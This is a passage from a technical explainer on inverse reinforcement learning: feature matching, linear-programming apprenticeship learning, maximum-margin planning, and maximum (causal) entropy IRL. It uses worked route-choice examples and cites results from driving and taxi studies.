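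Syed and Schapire solve the game with a multiplicative-weights algorithm. All features start with equal weight. In each round, the learner computes the best policy for the current weights and compares its feature expectations with the expert's. It then multiplies each weight by a factor that is smaller the better the policy did on that feature, so the weight shifts towards features on which the learner lags. The final policy is an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds. The number of rounds grows with ln k, whereas the bound in Theorem 1 grows with k ln k. Going from 10 features to 1,000 only triples ln k.

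An experiment in a driving simulator compared the two methods using three features: speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. A bad expert drove slowly, hit 2.23 cars per second and left the road 8 times per second. The projection algorithm reproduced all three figures exactly. The game method drove at medium speed, had no collisions and stayed on the road. With a fast expert who was indifferent to collisions, the game method matched the expert's speed and cut collisions from 1.1 to 0.5 per second.

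The demonstrations contributed little to the improvement over the bad expert. Syed and Schapire also ran the method without an expert, by setting μ_E to zero, and the learner again drove at medium speed without colliding or leaving the road. It relied on the designer's knowledge that speed is good and that collisions and grass are bad. When the designer doesn't know a feature's sign, Syed and Schapire advise including both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature forces v* to zero, and the learner goes back to imitating the expert.

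### A single linear program

Both approaches solve many reinforcement learning problems and end with a mixture of policies. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, replaced the whole procedure with one linear program, an approach that Abbeel and Ng had suggested as future work. Its unknowns are the occupancy measure x(s, a), the expected discounted number of times a policy visits state s and takes action a there. An occupancy measure has to satisfy a conservation law in each state:

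Σₐ x(s, a) = α(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′),

where α(s) is the probability of starting in s. The left side counts the visits to s, and the right side counts the ways of getting there, by starting in s or by arriving from another state. Conversely, any nonnegative x that satisfies these equations is the occupancy measure of a policy, namely the one that takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a)/Σ_b x(s, b).

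Feature expectations are linear in x, because each feature's total is the sum of x(s, a) times the feature's value. The game therefore becomes:

maximise B, subject to B ≤ μᵢ(x) − μ_E,ᵢ for every feature i, the conservation law, and x ≥ 0.

At the solution, B is the learner's smallest advantage over the expert. Any mixture of policies can also be converted into a single policy that needs no random draw at the start, by averaging the occupancy measures of its members and dividing each state-action occupancy by the total for its state. The new policy has the same feature expectations as the mixture and therefore the same value.

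Syed and colleagues timed how long each method took to find a policy worth at least 95% of the expert's value. On a grid of 256 by 256 cells with 64 features, the linear program took about 10 minutes and the faster version of the game method took about 24. On a grid of 48 by 48 cells with 2,304 features, one for each cell, the linear program took 11 seconds and the faster game method took 23 minutes.

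The experts in those tests were optimal. In a driving simulator, the researchers also used experts who each cared about only one of the three features, then scored the learned policies on 10,000 random sets of weights.

| Expert | Expert's average value | Linear program | Multiplicative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives fast | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoids collisions | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Stays on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

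Both methods beat all three experts, but the linear program did so by a much smaller margin. The two methods have the same theoretical guarantee, which covers only the worst case. Syed and colleagues suggest that when several policies are better than the expert's, the linear program does not choose well among them. They recommend the slower method when the expert may be far from optimal.

### Is matching the right goal?

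A learner that matches the expert's feature expectations does as well as the expert under every linear cost. Ratliff and colleagues objected in 2006 that this is a strong requirement, because such a learner is near-optimal for every linear cost. That is true only for costs under which the expert is near-optimal, but doing as well as the expert under every linear cost is still a lot to ask if the aim is just to drive a robot along sensible paths.

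*Learning to Search* (Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, 2009) put the objection more sharply, calling matching "simultaneously over-constrained and ill-posed". It is over-constrained because on real problems there is almost never an optimal policy with the demonstrated feature totals. Experts are rarely optimal and do not act in the simplified model that the planner uses. In the commuter's case, no single route has totals of (8.4, 1.8, 1.4). Allowing mixtures removes this difficulty but makes the problem ill-posed, since infinitely many mixtures may match and they can behave very differently. Suppose route A has a twin on the other side of the river, also with 10 motorway miles, 1 local mile and 1 left turn. The learner could then take A on 80% of mornings, take the twin on those mornings instead, or split them between the two in any proportion.

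If the true reward is linear in the features, the ambiguity doesn't affect performance, because all of these mixtures have the same value. But it matters to anyone who wants to predict which side of the river the driver will be on, or who suspects that the features leave something out. Ziebart and colleagues resolve it by choosing the matching distribution over paths with the highest entropy, as a later section explains. In *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, Junca and Leiva (2025) instead use the designer's initial guess at the cost. They add a term to the game that keeps the learned cost close to this guess; without it, their method reduces to ordinary apprenticeship learning. The added term narrows down the plausible costs when the expert is suboptimal, provided the designer's guess is reasonable.

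The inequality also limits the loss when the match is only approximate, so exact matching isn't necessary. But this limit is of little use if the expert can do something the learner cannot. Arbital gives the example of a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star and the learner is unable to. The weights that best separate the human's play from the learner's may then reward collecting stars and little else. A learner trained on those weights could score very few points, even if it was capable of scoring as high as the human. Christiano suggests changing the demonstrations by having the human look at the weights, stop collecting stars, and play again.

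Instead of trying to match feature expectations, Ratliff and his co-authors looked for a cost function under which the planner's best path stays close to the demonstrated one, whether or not the demonstrator was maximising any reward.

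## How does maximum-margin planning learn costs from demonstrated paths?

Maximum-margin planning learns from maps on which an expert has drawn a path from a start to a goal. The algorithm looks for one set of weights, shared by all the maps, that turns each cell's features into a cost. On a new map, a standard planner such as the search algorithm A* uses the same weights to find the lowest-cost path. The method works if that path resembles the one the expert would have drawn.

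Maximum-margin planning does not require the expert to be maximising any reward, so the costs are only a means of getting the planner to produce the right paths. Ratliff and colleagues likened the method to discriminative learning in statistics, and feature matching to generative learning. A generative method models how the data arose, while a discriminative method only learns to give the right output for each input.

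### A margin that grows with the mistake

Write f(ξ) for the total features along a path ξ, so that the path costs w·f(ξ), and write ξ_E for the expert's path. The obvious requirement is that no other path between the same two points should cost less than ξ_E. Weights of zero satisfy it, as they satisfied Ng and Russell's condition. Ratliff and colleagues therefore require the expert's path to win by a margin, and they make the margin larger for worse imitations:

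w·f(ξ_E) ≤ w·f(ξ) − L(ξ) for every path ξ.

The designer defines L(ξ), the loss of path ξ. A simple choice is the number of cells on ξ that the expert did not visit. The expert's path then has zero loss, a path that strays by one cell must have a cost only slightly higher than the expert's, and a path through a different part of the map must have a much higher cost. Ratliff and colleagues got somewhat better results by smoothing this count, so that cells close to the expert's path add little to the loss.

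As in Ng and Russell's linear program, a margin is meaningless unless something limits the size of the weights, so the method looks for the weights with the smallest ‖w‖² that achieve the margins. This makes the result depend on the units of the features. If the designer records local distance in tenths of a mile instead of miles, the feature's values become ten times larger, and a weight one tenth the size has the same effect on cost. The penalty on large weights then favours explanations that use local distance.

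### Slack and the quadratic program

There may be no weights that achieve every margin on every map. Each training example i therefore gets a slack variable ζᵢ, which measures how far the expert's path falls short, and the objective charges for it:

minimise (λ/2)‖w‖² + (1/N) Σᵢ ζᵢ

subject to w·f(ξ_E,i) ≤ min over ξ of [w·f(ξ) − Lᵢ(ξ)] + ζᵢ for every example i.

The number λ sets the balance between small weights and small violations. A large map has an enormous number of paths, but the constraint only has to include the one with the lowest value of cost minus loss. If the cost of the expert's path is no higher than that value, it is also below the cost of every other path by at least that path's margin.

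Ratliff and colleagues showed how to write this as a quadratic program by replacing the minimum over paths with one unknown value per state and one linear inequality per state-action pair. The program grows only in proportion to the size of the maps, but it still gets large. A 1,000-by-1,000-cell map with eight moves from each cell adds a million unknowns and about eight million inequalities.

Researchers in inverse optimisation, which infers an objective from somebody's solutions to optimisation problems, later reached a similar method through geometry. If some weights explain all the data, Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023), in *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, choose the weight vector whose direction is furthest from the boundary of the set of such weights. If no weights do, they relax this rule into a loss function. In special cases, the result is the same as the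 structured support vector machine, the family of methods that includes maximum-margin planning.

### Planning inside the training loop

At the solution, each slack variable is exactly as large as the violation it covers. Substituting the violations for the slack variables removes the constraints and leaves one function of the weights:

R(w) = (λ/2)‖w‖² + (1/N) Σᵢ { w·f(ξ_E,i) − min over ξ of [w·f(ξ) − Lᵢ(ξ)] }

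This is the hinge form of the objective. The term in braces is zero if the expert's path costs less than every other path by at least that path's margin, and otherwise it equals the largest shortfall. R is convex, so every local minimum is a global one.

The term in braces is also an upper limit on the planner's actual loss. Let ξ̂ be the cheapest path under the weights w, without any adjustment for loss. Then

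term ≥ w·f(ξ_E) − w·f(ξ̂) + L(ξ̂) ≥ L(ξ̂).

The first step holds because ξ̂ is one of the paths over which the minimum is taken, and the second holds because ξ̂ costs no more than ξ_E. The loss L(ξ̂) is hard to minimise directly because it stays constant as the weights change, then jumps when the planner switches to another path.

Finding the minimum in braces is an ordinary planning problem on an altered map. In this step, called loss-augmented planning, the algorithm subtracts each cell's loss from its cost and runs the planner. The subtraction lowers the cost of cells away from the expert's path, so the expert's path has the lowest total cost on the altered map only if its original cost is lower than every other path's by the required margin.

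Let ξ* be the path that the planner returns. For weights close to w, the minimum is w·f(ξ*) − L(ξ*), and its slope with respect to the weights is f(ξ*). With one training example, the slope of R is therefore

g = f(ξ_E) − f(ξ*) + λw.

Apart from the last term, this is a difference of two feature counts. The algorithm then replaces w with w − αg, where α is the step size. This lowers the cost of features that are more common on the expert's path and raises the cost of those more common on the planner's path. R has kinks where two paths tie, so g is strictly a subgradient, and either path can be used to compute it. Each update requires one run of the planner per example and no quadratic programming. A* needs positive costs, so the algorithm moves the weights back into the allowed range whenever a step takes them out of it.

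### One update on the three routes

Suppose the commuter demonstrates route A once, and the designer gives routes A, B and C losses of 0, 2 and 3. We start from the commuter's true costs of 1 per motorway mile, 2 per local mile and 0.5 per left turn.

| Route | Features | Loss | Cost | Cost minus loss | Cost after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 1, 1) | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 7.75 |
| B | (2, 5, 3) | 2 | 13.5 | 11.5 | 13.85 |
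| C | (0, 7, 0) | 3 | 14 | 11 | 16.1 |

The loss-augmented planner picks C. Ignoring the λw term, the subgradient is

g = (10, 1, 1) − (0, 7, 0) = (10, −6, 1),

and a step of 0.05 changes the weights from (1, 2, 0.5) to (0.5, 2.3, 0.45). Route A now beats B by 6.1 and C by 8.35, well over the required 2 and 3, so this example produces no further change.

Route A already had the lowest cost before the update, but the other two routes cost only 1 and 1.5 more, so the algorithm moved the weights away from the true costs. The planner still chooses correctly among these three routes, but not once the new road opens. Under the new weights, route D (6 motorway miles, 2 local miles and 1 left turn) costs 8.05, which is more than A, so the planner would stay on A although the driver prefers D.

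A demonstration on the map with the new road fixes this. Suppose the driver takes D there, and A has a loss of 2, with B and C at 2 and 3 as before. The loss-augmented planner picks A, the subgradient is (6, 2, 1) − (10, 1, 1) = (−4, 1, 0), and the same step gives weights of (0.7, 2.25, 0.45). D now costs 9.15 and A costs 9.7, so the planner takes D when it is available, although the difference is still less than the full margin. On the old map, A is still easily the cheapest path.

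### How fast it learns

Ratliff and colleagues' first theorem concerns a fixed set of examples. It assumes a constant step size α of at most 1/λ, and subgradients no longer than some number C in a region around the best weights w*. After t steps,

‖w_t − w*‖² ≤ (1 − αλ)ᵗ ‖w₀ − w*‖² + αC²/λ.

The first term shrinks by a constant factor at every step, but the second does not shrink, so the weights end up near w* but not necessarily at it. A smaller step size brings them closer but takes longer. If the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/t, the weights do reach w*, but at a slower rate.

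In the second theorem, the maps arrive one at a time. The robot plans a path on each, then sees the expert's path and updates the weights. Suppose the features are bounded and some w* achieves every margin on every map without slack. If the designer also knows the number of maps n and the length of w* in advance, and uses them to set λ, the robot's total loss grows no faster than

‖w*‖ √(n(1 + ln n)).

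The average loss per map therefore tends to zero. Increasing the number of maps from 100 to 10,000 makes the bound on that average about seven times smaller. The bound does not depend on map size because the margin grows with the loss. If the method treated all wrong paths alike, the bound would be much weaker and would grow with the size of the map.

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, in *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction* (2007), dropped the strong assumption that perfect weights exist, but their bound then includes w*'s own margin violations. The robot's average loss therefore need not approach zero, and the guarantee may be of little use if the features are poor. They also proved that, for independent examples from the same source, the expected loss on a new example is with high probability at most the average training error plus a term that shrinks in proportion to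 one over the square root of the number of examples. This result requires the learner to use the average of the weights from all the steps rather than only the final weights.

Robots often use planners that find good paths rather than the best ones. The 2007 paper shows that small errors in the subgradient raise the long-run bound only by a constant factor. However, Ratliff and colleagues point out that an approximate planner's errors are not quite the kind the proof covers.

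### Satellite images and laser scans

The experiments used A* on grids with moves to the eight neighbouring cells. In the satellite experiment, one planner learned to follow roads and another learned to hide among trees, each from a single demonstrated path. Both then planned paths in a different region from the one used for training. The results are only qualitative, since they are presented as pictures of the learned costs and paths, but they show that the same features and algorithm can produce opposite behaviours from one example each.

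On the helicopter's laser scans, the learned paths often matched the expert's in regions outside the training data. Where the two differed, the learned paths still kept to roads and avoided buildings and grass. This too is a judgement from pictures, but on these scans Ratliff and colleagues also compared the method with two alternatives.

The first was a classifier that predicted the expert's next move from the features of the current cell and the distance and direction to the goal. It usually got 70% to 85% of the moves right, but its paths were poor. If errors are independent, even a classifier that is right 85% of the time has only about a 4% chance of getting 20 moves in a row right.

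For the second, a person labelled regions of the map as low, medium or high cost, and a regression learned costs from the labels. This person knew the planner well, could retrain and look at the results, and had already seen the cost maps from maximum-margin planning. The costs looked reasonable, but the paths were much worse. Maximum-margin planning had a clearly lower loss on held-out data than the hand-labelled costs, and the classifier did far worse than either. This is the only quantitative comparison in the paper. The labeller's advantages make the result more convincing, although it comes from one dataset.

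The linear method depended on good features. When Ratliff and colleagues later tested it with only blurred copies of a greyscale satellite image as features, it learned nearly uniform costs and planned little more than the shortest path. Their nonlinear successors to the method avoided this failure.

### When no cost makes the demonstration win

Ziebart and colleagues objected that maximum-margin planning has serious drawbacks when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. They said this happens often, because either the expert is imperfect or the planner's model omits something the expert was responding to.

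Slack is a partial answer. Consider again the commuter who takes route A on 80% of mornings and route B on 20%. Suppose each route has a loss of 2 when the driver took the other, and C is too expensive to matter. A then has to beat B by 2 on most mornings, and B has to beat A by 2 on the rest, which is impossible. If B costs d more than A, with d between −2 and 2, the average slack is

0.8(2 − d) + 0.2(2 + d) = 2 − 0.6d.

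This is smallest at d = 2, and beyond that the slack on the B mornings makes it rise again. The algorithm therefore learns costs that make A's total 2 lower than B's, and the planner takes A every day. That is a sensible prediction if it has to be a single route, but it will be wrong on a fifth of mornings. The model can't represent the driver sometimes taking B, because it assigns no probabilities to paths.

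Slack works less well when the planner could never choose the expert's path. Ratliff and colleagues (2009) give the example of a person who swings unnecessarily wide around some obstacles on uniform grass. If the person's path crosses 105 identical cells and the planner's crosses 100, their feature counts differ by five cells of grass, and every update lowers the cost of grass. Slack permits the violation but still penalizes it, and lowering the cost of grass reduces the penalty. In their illustration, this one path lowered the cost of grass so far that the planner no longer reproduced a second demonstration, which it could otherwise have matched.

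They proposed dividing each path's feature counts by their overall size before subtracting, so that two paths over the same terrain cancel out even if their lengths differ. Another remedy is to accept the lowest-cost path within a corridor around the expert's path. This makes the objective non-convex, but they found the local minima satisfactory when they had more than a few examples.

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) says that maximum-margin planning scales well because it only has to call a planner, but that it copes badly with real-world noise and has lost favour to probabilistic methods. On driving routes in nine metropolitan areas, maximum-margin planning with linear rewards predicted the exact route 42.4% of the time, compared with 42.7% for hand-tuned costs and 45.2% for the maximum-entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues, also with linear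 rewards. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, maximum-margin planning beat the hand-tuned costs by 46.9% to 44.8%, but maximum entropy reached 49.1%.

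## Why does maximum entropy lead to a linear reward?

Maximum-margin planning predicts that the commuter takes route A every morning, although he or she takes route B on one morning in five. A model of this behavior has to give every path a probability. Many sets of probabilities reproduce the commuter's average features, and Ziebart and colleagues chose the set with the highest entropy. Like Abbeel and Ng, they assumed that the reward is linear, but their calculation produces a linear reward without using that assumption.

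The entropy of a distribution p over paths ξ is

H(p) = −Σ p(ξ) ln p(ξ).

Entropy is zero if one path is certain and largest if all paths are equally likely. A distribution with less entropy than the data allow implies preferences that the data don't support. In their taxi paper, Ziebart and colleagues imagine a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both totals by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip but one, and on that trip driving in circles for 136 miles and crossing 12 bridges. The highest-entropy distribution spreads the miles and bridges over many trips.

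Maximizing entropy also determines how to divide the driver's 80% between route A and the route across the river with the same features. An even split has an entropy of 1.05, compared with 0.50 if A gets the full 80%, so the model predicts 40% for each. If the driver never crosses the river, that prediction is badly wrong, but an observer who records only these features could not detect the error.

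*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) mentions another justification for choosing the highest-entropy distribution. Suppose an adversary picks the true distribution from those that fit the averages, and the predictor receives a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the outcome that occurs. Predicting with the highest-entropy distribution that fits the averages minimizes the worst-case expected penalty.

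### The derivation

Let f(ξ) be the total features along path ξ, and f̃ the expert's average totals. The problem is to

maximise −Σ p(ξ) ln p(ξ)

subject to Σ p(ξ)f(ξ) = f̃ and Σ p(ξ) = 1.

Lagrange's method adds each constraint to the objective, multiplied by an unknown number called a multiplier. There is one multiplier wᵢ for each feature, and one more, η, for the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1:

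−Σ p(ξ) ln p(ξ) + w·(Σ p(ξ)f(ξ) − f̃) + η(Σ p(ξ) − 1).

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each p(ξ) is zero:

−ln p(ξ) − 1 + w·f(ξ) + η = 0.

Therefore ln p(ξ) equals w·f(ξ) plus a constant that is the same for every path. Choosing the constant so that the probabilities sum to 1 gives

p(ξ) = exp(w·f(ξ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(w·f(ξ)).

Here w·f(ξ) acts as the reward. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by e, about 2.72. The reward is a weighted sum because each matching constraint contributes one term, its multiplier times its feature, and these multipliers are the reward weights.

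The reward therefore depends on which features the analyst chooses to match. To get a term for driving fast through a crowd, for example, the analyst has to match the average product of speed and the number of nearby pedestrians. For machines with continuous states, *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) matches the averages of squares and products, which leads to a quadratic cost that is still linear in its weights.

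The derivation yields a linear reward because the analyst decides that certain averages matter and assumes nothing else, so it is not evidence that people's rewards are linear. The analyst's judgement about which features to include matters as much as before.

If the expert's average for feature i rises slightly, the highest achievable entropy changes at the rate −wᵢ, where wᵢ is that feature's multiplier. A weight of −2 on local miles means that the driver's avoidance of local roads rules out a lot of otherwise plausible behaviour. If the weight is zero, the model would have matched the expert's average for that feature without the constraint.

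The formula is the multinomial logit model from economics, with whole trajectories as the alternatives and a scale constant of 1. With two alternatives, it becomes the logistic curve used in preference learning. Gammelli and colleagues' derivation also uses a distribution over trajectories and produces a single weight vector, although they introduce the method as a search for a distribution over reward functions.

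### Fitting the weights

Under the commuter's true weights, (−1, −2, −0.5), the three routes have these probabilities:

| Route | Reward | exp(reward), relative to A | Model | Driver | Model after one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12.5 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| B | −13.5 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| C | −14 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.06 |

Zero weights no longer fit every driver, because they give each route a probability of one third. Doubling the weights also changes the prediction, raising A's probability to 0.84. The size of the weights therefore reflects how reliably the driver picks the best route, which no method based on optimal behaviour could learn.

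To fit the weights, the algorithm maximises the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the demonstrations. The average log probability of a demonstration is w·f̃ − ln Z(w), and its gradient is

f̃ − Σ p(ξ)f(ξ),

the expert's feature counts minus the model's. For the commuter, this is (8.4, 1.8, 1.4) − (6.75, 2.77, 1.32) = (1.65, −0.97, 0.08). The model drives too few motorway miles and too many local ones, so an update makes motorway miles cheaper and local miles dearer. A step of 0.05 produces the last column of the table.

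In maximum-margin planning, the second count comes from a single path, whereas here it is an average over all paths. When the gradient reaches zero, the counts match, so maximising the likelihood solves the original entropy problem. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee then applies, and the model earns as much as the expert under any linear reward. (A later section covers whether the best weights are unique.)

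In this example the gradient never quite reaches zero. The only distribution over the three routes that matches the driver exactly puts 80% on A, 20% on B and nothing on C, but the model can't give C zero probability because an exponential is always positive. The reward of A settles at ln 4 ≈ 1.39 above that of B, while the gap between A and C keeps growing without limit. The squared-weight penalty that Ziebart and colleagues used in the taxi paper also prevents this unlimited growth, but makes the match slightly inexact.

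### Summing over paths without listing them

A city has far too many routes to list. The backward-forward algorithm computes the model's feature counts without doing so. For a trip with a known origin and destination on a road network, it works as follows:

1. Set Z to 1 at the destination and 0 everywhere else.
2. Work backwards. For each junction s, add up over the roads a leading out of it: Z(s) = Σₐ exp(w·f(s, a)) Z(s′), where s′ is the junction at the far end. Repeat until the values settle. Z(s) is then the sum of exp(reward) over all paths from s to the destination.
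3. Compute the probability of each road at each junction, exp(w·f(s, a)) Z(s′)/Z(s).
4. Work forwards. Start with one trip at the origin, divide it among the roads in these proportions, and keep going until it has all arrived.
5. Multiply the expected number of times the trip uses each road by that road's features, and add up.

The backward pass closely resembles ordinary planning. With V defined as ln Z, it becomes V(s) = ln Σₐ exp(w·f(s, a) + V(s′)). Replacing ln Σₐ exp with a maximum over roads would give the standard equation for the best route.

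Ziebart and colleagues note that when paths can loop, the sum of path weights can diverge even if every reward is negative. Suppose every junction offers two ways on, each with a reward of −0.5. Each extra step doubles the number of paths but multiplies each path's weight by only 0.61, so the paths' combined weight grows by 21% a step. In their taxi study, Ziebart and colleagues considered only a fixed class of reasonably good paths, which avoided this problem and saved computing time.

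### Label bias

Earlier models assigned probabilities to behaviour one action at a time. In the models of Ramachandran and Amir (2007) and of Neu and Szepesvári (2007), the driver chooses a road at each junction with probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the reward of the best route that begins with that road.

Ziebart and colleagues objected to the action-based model with an example of three equally good paths from A to B. Paths 1 and 2 share a road at first and then separate, while path 3 is separate from the start. The action-based model gives each of the two roads out of A 50%, then splits the shared road's half between paths 1 and 2, so the three paths get 25%, 25% and 50%. The maximum-entropy model gives each path a third. If the three paths reach B by different roads, the action-based model also gives each a third on the return trip from B to A, even though the paths haven't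 changed.

This effect is called label bias. The action-based model divides probability separately at each fork, so paths that pass through many forks end up with less of it. This can make the best path less likely than a worse one. If path 1's reward is 0.4 higher than that of the other two paths, the action-based model gives it 60% at each of its two forks, or 36% overall, while path 3 gets 40%. Under maximum entropy, path 1 gets 43% and the others get 29% each.

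Giving every path its own share creates the opposite problem when some paths are nearly the same. If a new bridge opens a route nearly identical to A, the probability of taking either one is 77%, up from 63% for A alone, merely because there are now two of them. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested whether people behave like this by asking participants to choose a path around an obstacle on a grid. With one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. A separate group saw two more paths on the right, much like the existing one. Under the exponential formula, the share going left would fall to 23%, but 41% of this group went left.

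Bobu and colleagues propose dividing each path's weight by a measure of how many other paths have similar features. Their method predicted 47.5%, which was statistically compatible with what people did. The group had only 37 people, but the exponential formula's prediction was far off. The result does not support the action-based models, because their probabilities depend on where roads fork, not on how similar the routes are.

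### Twenty-five taxi drivers

The taxi study compared these approaches on real trips. Ziebart and colleagues recorded the positions of 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh for 12 weeks, covering over 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They matched the positions to a map with more than 300,000 road segments and 900,000 transitions between them, then split the data into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% as too short, too noisy or too roundabout, trained on a fifth of the remaining trips, and tested on the other 7,403.

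Each model received a trip's origin and destination and predicted the route. The learned models all used the same road and turn features.

| Model | Distance matched | Trips with at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest path | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
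| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy was best on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant. It led the action-based models by only about one percentage point in predicting a single route, so label bias did little harm there. The difference in log probability was larger in practical terms. On average, the maximum-entropy model gave the drivers' actual paths nearly three times the probability that the action-based models did.

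With features for the time of day, traffic and individual road segments, Ziebart and colleagues later matched 82.6% of the distance and 61.0% of trips. That version also trained on 80% of the trips instead of 20%, so the extra features may not explain all of the improvement.

Because the model assigns probabilities to paths, it can also be used to predict a driver's destination. By Bayes' theorem, a destination becomes more likely as the total weight of the paths to it from the driver's current position rises relative to the total weight of all paths to it from the origin. If a driver heads west, eastern destinations become unlikely, because heading west is a poor way to start a trip east. After 20% of a trip, the average prediction error was 5.8 km, compared with 7.3 km for the best version of an earlier system called Predestination.

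Summing over all paths takes more computation than finding the best one. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* describes a method whose planning horizon sets the balance between random policies, which are more robust, and deterministic planners, which need less computation. The resulting policy improved route quality by 16–24% worldwide.

### When actions have uncertain outcomes

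On a road map, turning left always leads to the same street. When chance affects the outcome, a path's probability depends on luck as well as on the driver's choices, and the derivation above no longer applies directly. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues imagined drawing the outcome of every possible action in advance, which makes the problem deterministic again, and then averaging over the draws. The exact average is intractable, because each draw has its own Z. They assumed that chance has a limited effect on behaviour and that Z is the same for every draw, which gives

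p(ξ) ≈ exp(w·f(ξ))/Z × (the probability of every chance outcome along ξ).

Suppose a commuter can take a safe route with a reward of −3 or a shortcut over a level crossing. The shortcut's reward is −1 when the barrier is up, which is half the time, and −20 when it is down. Its expected reward is −10.5, so a sensible driver avoids it. The formula gives the safe route a weight of exp(−3) = 0.050, the shortcut with the barrier up ½exp(−1) = 0.184, and the shortcut with the barrier down almost zero. The model therefore predicts that 79% of trips take the shortcut and find the barrier up, which is impossible because the barrier is up only half the time.

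The formula treats a chance outcome as something the driver can choose by accepting a penalty. Here the penalty for the lucky outcome is ln 2 = 0.69, so the shortcut scores −1.69, which is higher than the safe route's score. Gleave and Toyer use a similar example to show that the formula can imply a taste for risk that the driver doesn't have.

Maximum causal entropy, the correction that Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey introduced in 2010, changes what the method maximises. The entropy of whole paths is the sum of two parts, the randomness of the agent's choices and the randomness of the world. Maximising the sum favours actions with unpredictable results. Causal entropy counts only the choices:

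E[−Σₜ ln π(aₜ | sₜ)],

where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. Each choice may depend only on what the agent has seen so far. The chance probabilities are fixed, and the features must still match.

The solution works backwards from the last step. With the multipliers w in place, the agent in state s picks probabilities that maximise Σₐ π(a | s)[Q(s, a) − ln π(a | s)], where Q(s, a) is the value of action a and everything after it. The same derivative calculation as before gives π(a | s) proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), and the maximum is V(s) = ln Σₐ exp Q(s, a). The 2008 and 2010 versions differ only in how they value the future:

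- 2008: Q(s, a) = w·f(s, a) + ln E[exp V(s′)]
- 2010: Q(s, a) = w·f(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

The 2008 value is never lower than the 2010 value, and it is higher whenever an action has several possible outcomes that differ in value. The two are equal when each action has only one possible outcome, so the taxi study needed no correction. In the level-crossing example, the shortcut has a value of −10.5 under the 2010 version, which predicts that the driver takes it about once in 1,800 trips.

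The reward is still linear, with the multipliers as its weights, and the gradient is still the expert's feature counts minus the model's. Gleave and Toyer cautiously call it "(somewhat) justified" to read the multipliers as reward weights, because the equations for Q and V closely resemble those of ordinary planning.

Ziebart and colleagues compared causal entropy with the earlier treatment on a simulated chase. Three agents moved around a four-by-four grid, and their moves failed with varying probabilities. The causal model consistently predicted the agents' actions better across six versions of the game.

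Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that, among the distributions that match the expert's features, the 2008 formula gives exactly the one closest to what chance alone would produce, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They also found a separate fault in the published algorithm, which Ziebart confirmed to them. The backward pass uses the formula, but the forward pass uses the real chance probabilities. In the level-crossing example, the barrier is up on every shortcut trip under the formula but on half of them in the forward pass, so the computed feature counts, and therefore the gradient, are wrong.

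Snoswell and colleagues wrote an exact algorithm and compared it with the 2008 algorithm on a small simulated frozen lake where the agent slips. An agent that planned with the learned reward lost 55 in true value, summed over all starting states, when the reward came from the exact algorithm, and 634 when it came from the 2008 one. On taxi trips in Porto, the exact algorithm predicted routes better than assuming the shortest route, while the 2008 algorithm did far worse than that assumption. The contrast with Pittsburgh may come from the set-up, since the Porto model had a random starting point and the Pittsburgh model had a known origin and destination for each trip.

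Fitting by maximum likelihood does not require a linear reward. Any function of the state and action can replace w·f(s, a) in the equations for Q and V. The gradient of the log-likelihood is then the derivative of the reward with respect to its parameters, averaged over the expert's behavior, minus the same average over the model's behavior. Gleave and Toyer note that the feature-matching justification no longer holds when the reward is nonlinear, although the method still seems to work well in practice.

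## Which of these problems are convex, and what does the global optimum give?

With a linear reward w·f(s, a), fitting the weights in the maximum-entropy method is a convex problem, so a gradient method cannot get stuck at a poor answer, and runs that start from different weights end up with equally good fits. If some other function replaces w·f(s, a), the method loses this guarantee as well as its feature-matching justification. Zhu and colleagues point out that most existing approaches to inverse reinforcement learning solve a non-convex problem, which is a drawback where robustness and reproducibility are critical.

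### One proof for both kinds of objective

A function F is convex if its value at any point between w and w′ is at most the corresponding average of F(w) and F(w′). Suppose F(w) is the largest of several functions aₖ·w + bₖ, and let w̄ = pw + (1 − p)w′ with p between 0 and 1. Some k attains the maximum at w̄, so

F(w̄) = aₖ·w̄ + bₖ

= p(aₖ·w + bₖ) + (1 − p)(aₖ·w′ + bₖ)

≤ pF(w) + (1 − p)F(w′).

The second line uses linearity. The third holds because F is at least as large as every function on the list.

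The value of a policy, w·μ(π), is linear in the weights, so the value of the best policy is a maximum of linear functions and therefore convex. Maximum-margin planning minimises w·f(ξ_E) plus the maximum over paths of L(ξ) − w·f(ξ), which is also convex because adding a linear function to a convex one leaves it convex. Its penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² adds curvature in every direction, which makes the minimum unique.

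Maximum entropy has ln Z(w), the log of a sum of exponentials, in place of the best path. This too is a maximum of linear functions:

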